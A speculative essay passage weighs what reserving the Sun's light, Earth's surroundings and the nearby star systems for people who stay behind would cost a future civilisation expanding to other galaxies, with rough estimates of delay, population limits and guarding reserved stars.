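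The main sacrifice comes at the beginning, when the Sun is the only star anybody can use. If builders had to leave all its light alone and start their industry at the nearest star, a journey at 1 per cent of light speed would delay them by 420 years and lose them about 1,300 galaxies, which is still under one part in ten million. As a compromise, they could build a swarm that never shaded Earth, giving up only one part in two billion of the Sun's light. But they would have to dismantle Mercury or something like it, which some of those who stay would regard as a loss in itself.

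A fixed reserve would not support unlimited growth. If the population grew by 1 per cent a year, the sunlight reaching Earth would fall to today's power use per person in about 980 years. If people could use the Sun's entire output, this would take about 3,100 years. A promise to provide for everyone who stays, and for all their descendants, would need either a limit on population or a right to claim more resources later.

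Such a right would be worth something only if unclaimed stars remained. People born on Earth in 5,000 years might want to leave, but they would have had no say in how the stars were divided. Reserving the 10,000 or so star systems within 100 light years for them would set aside about one part in 10¹⁸ of the systems within reach, but somebody would have to guard those systems against earlier settlers.
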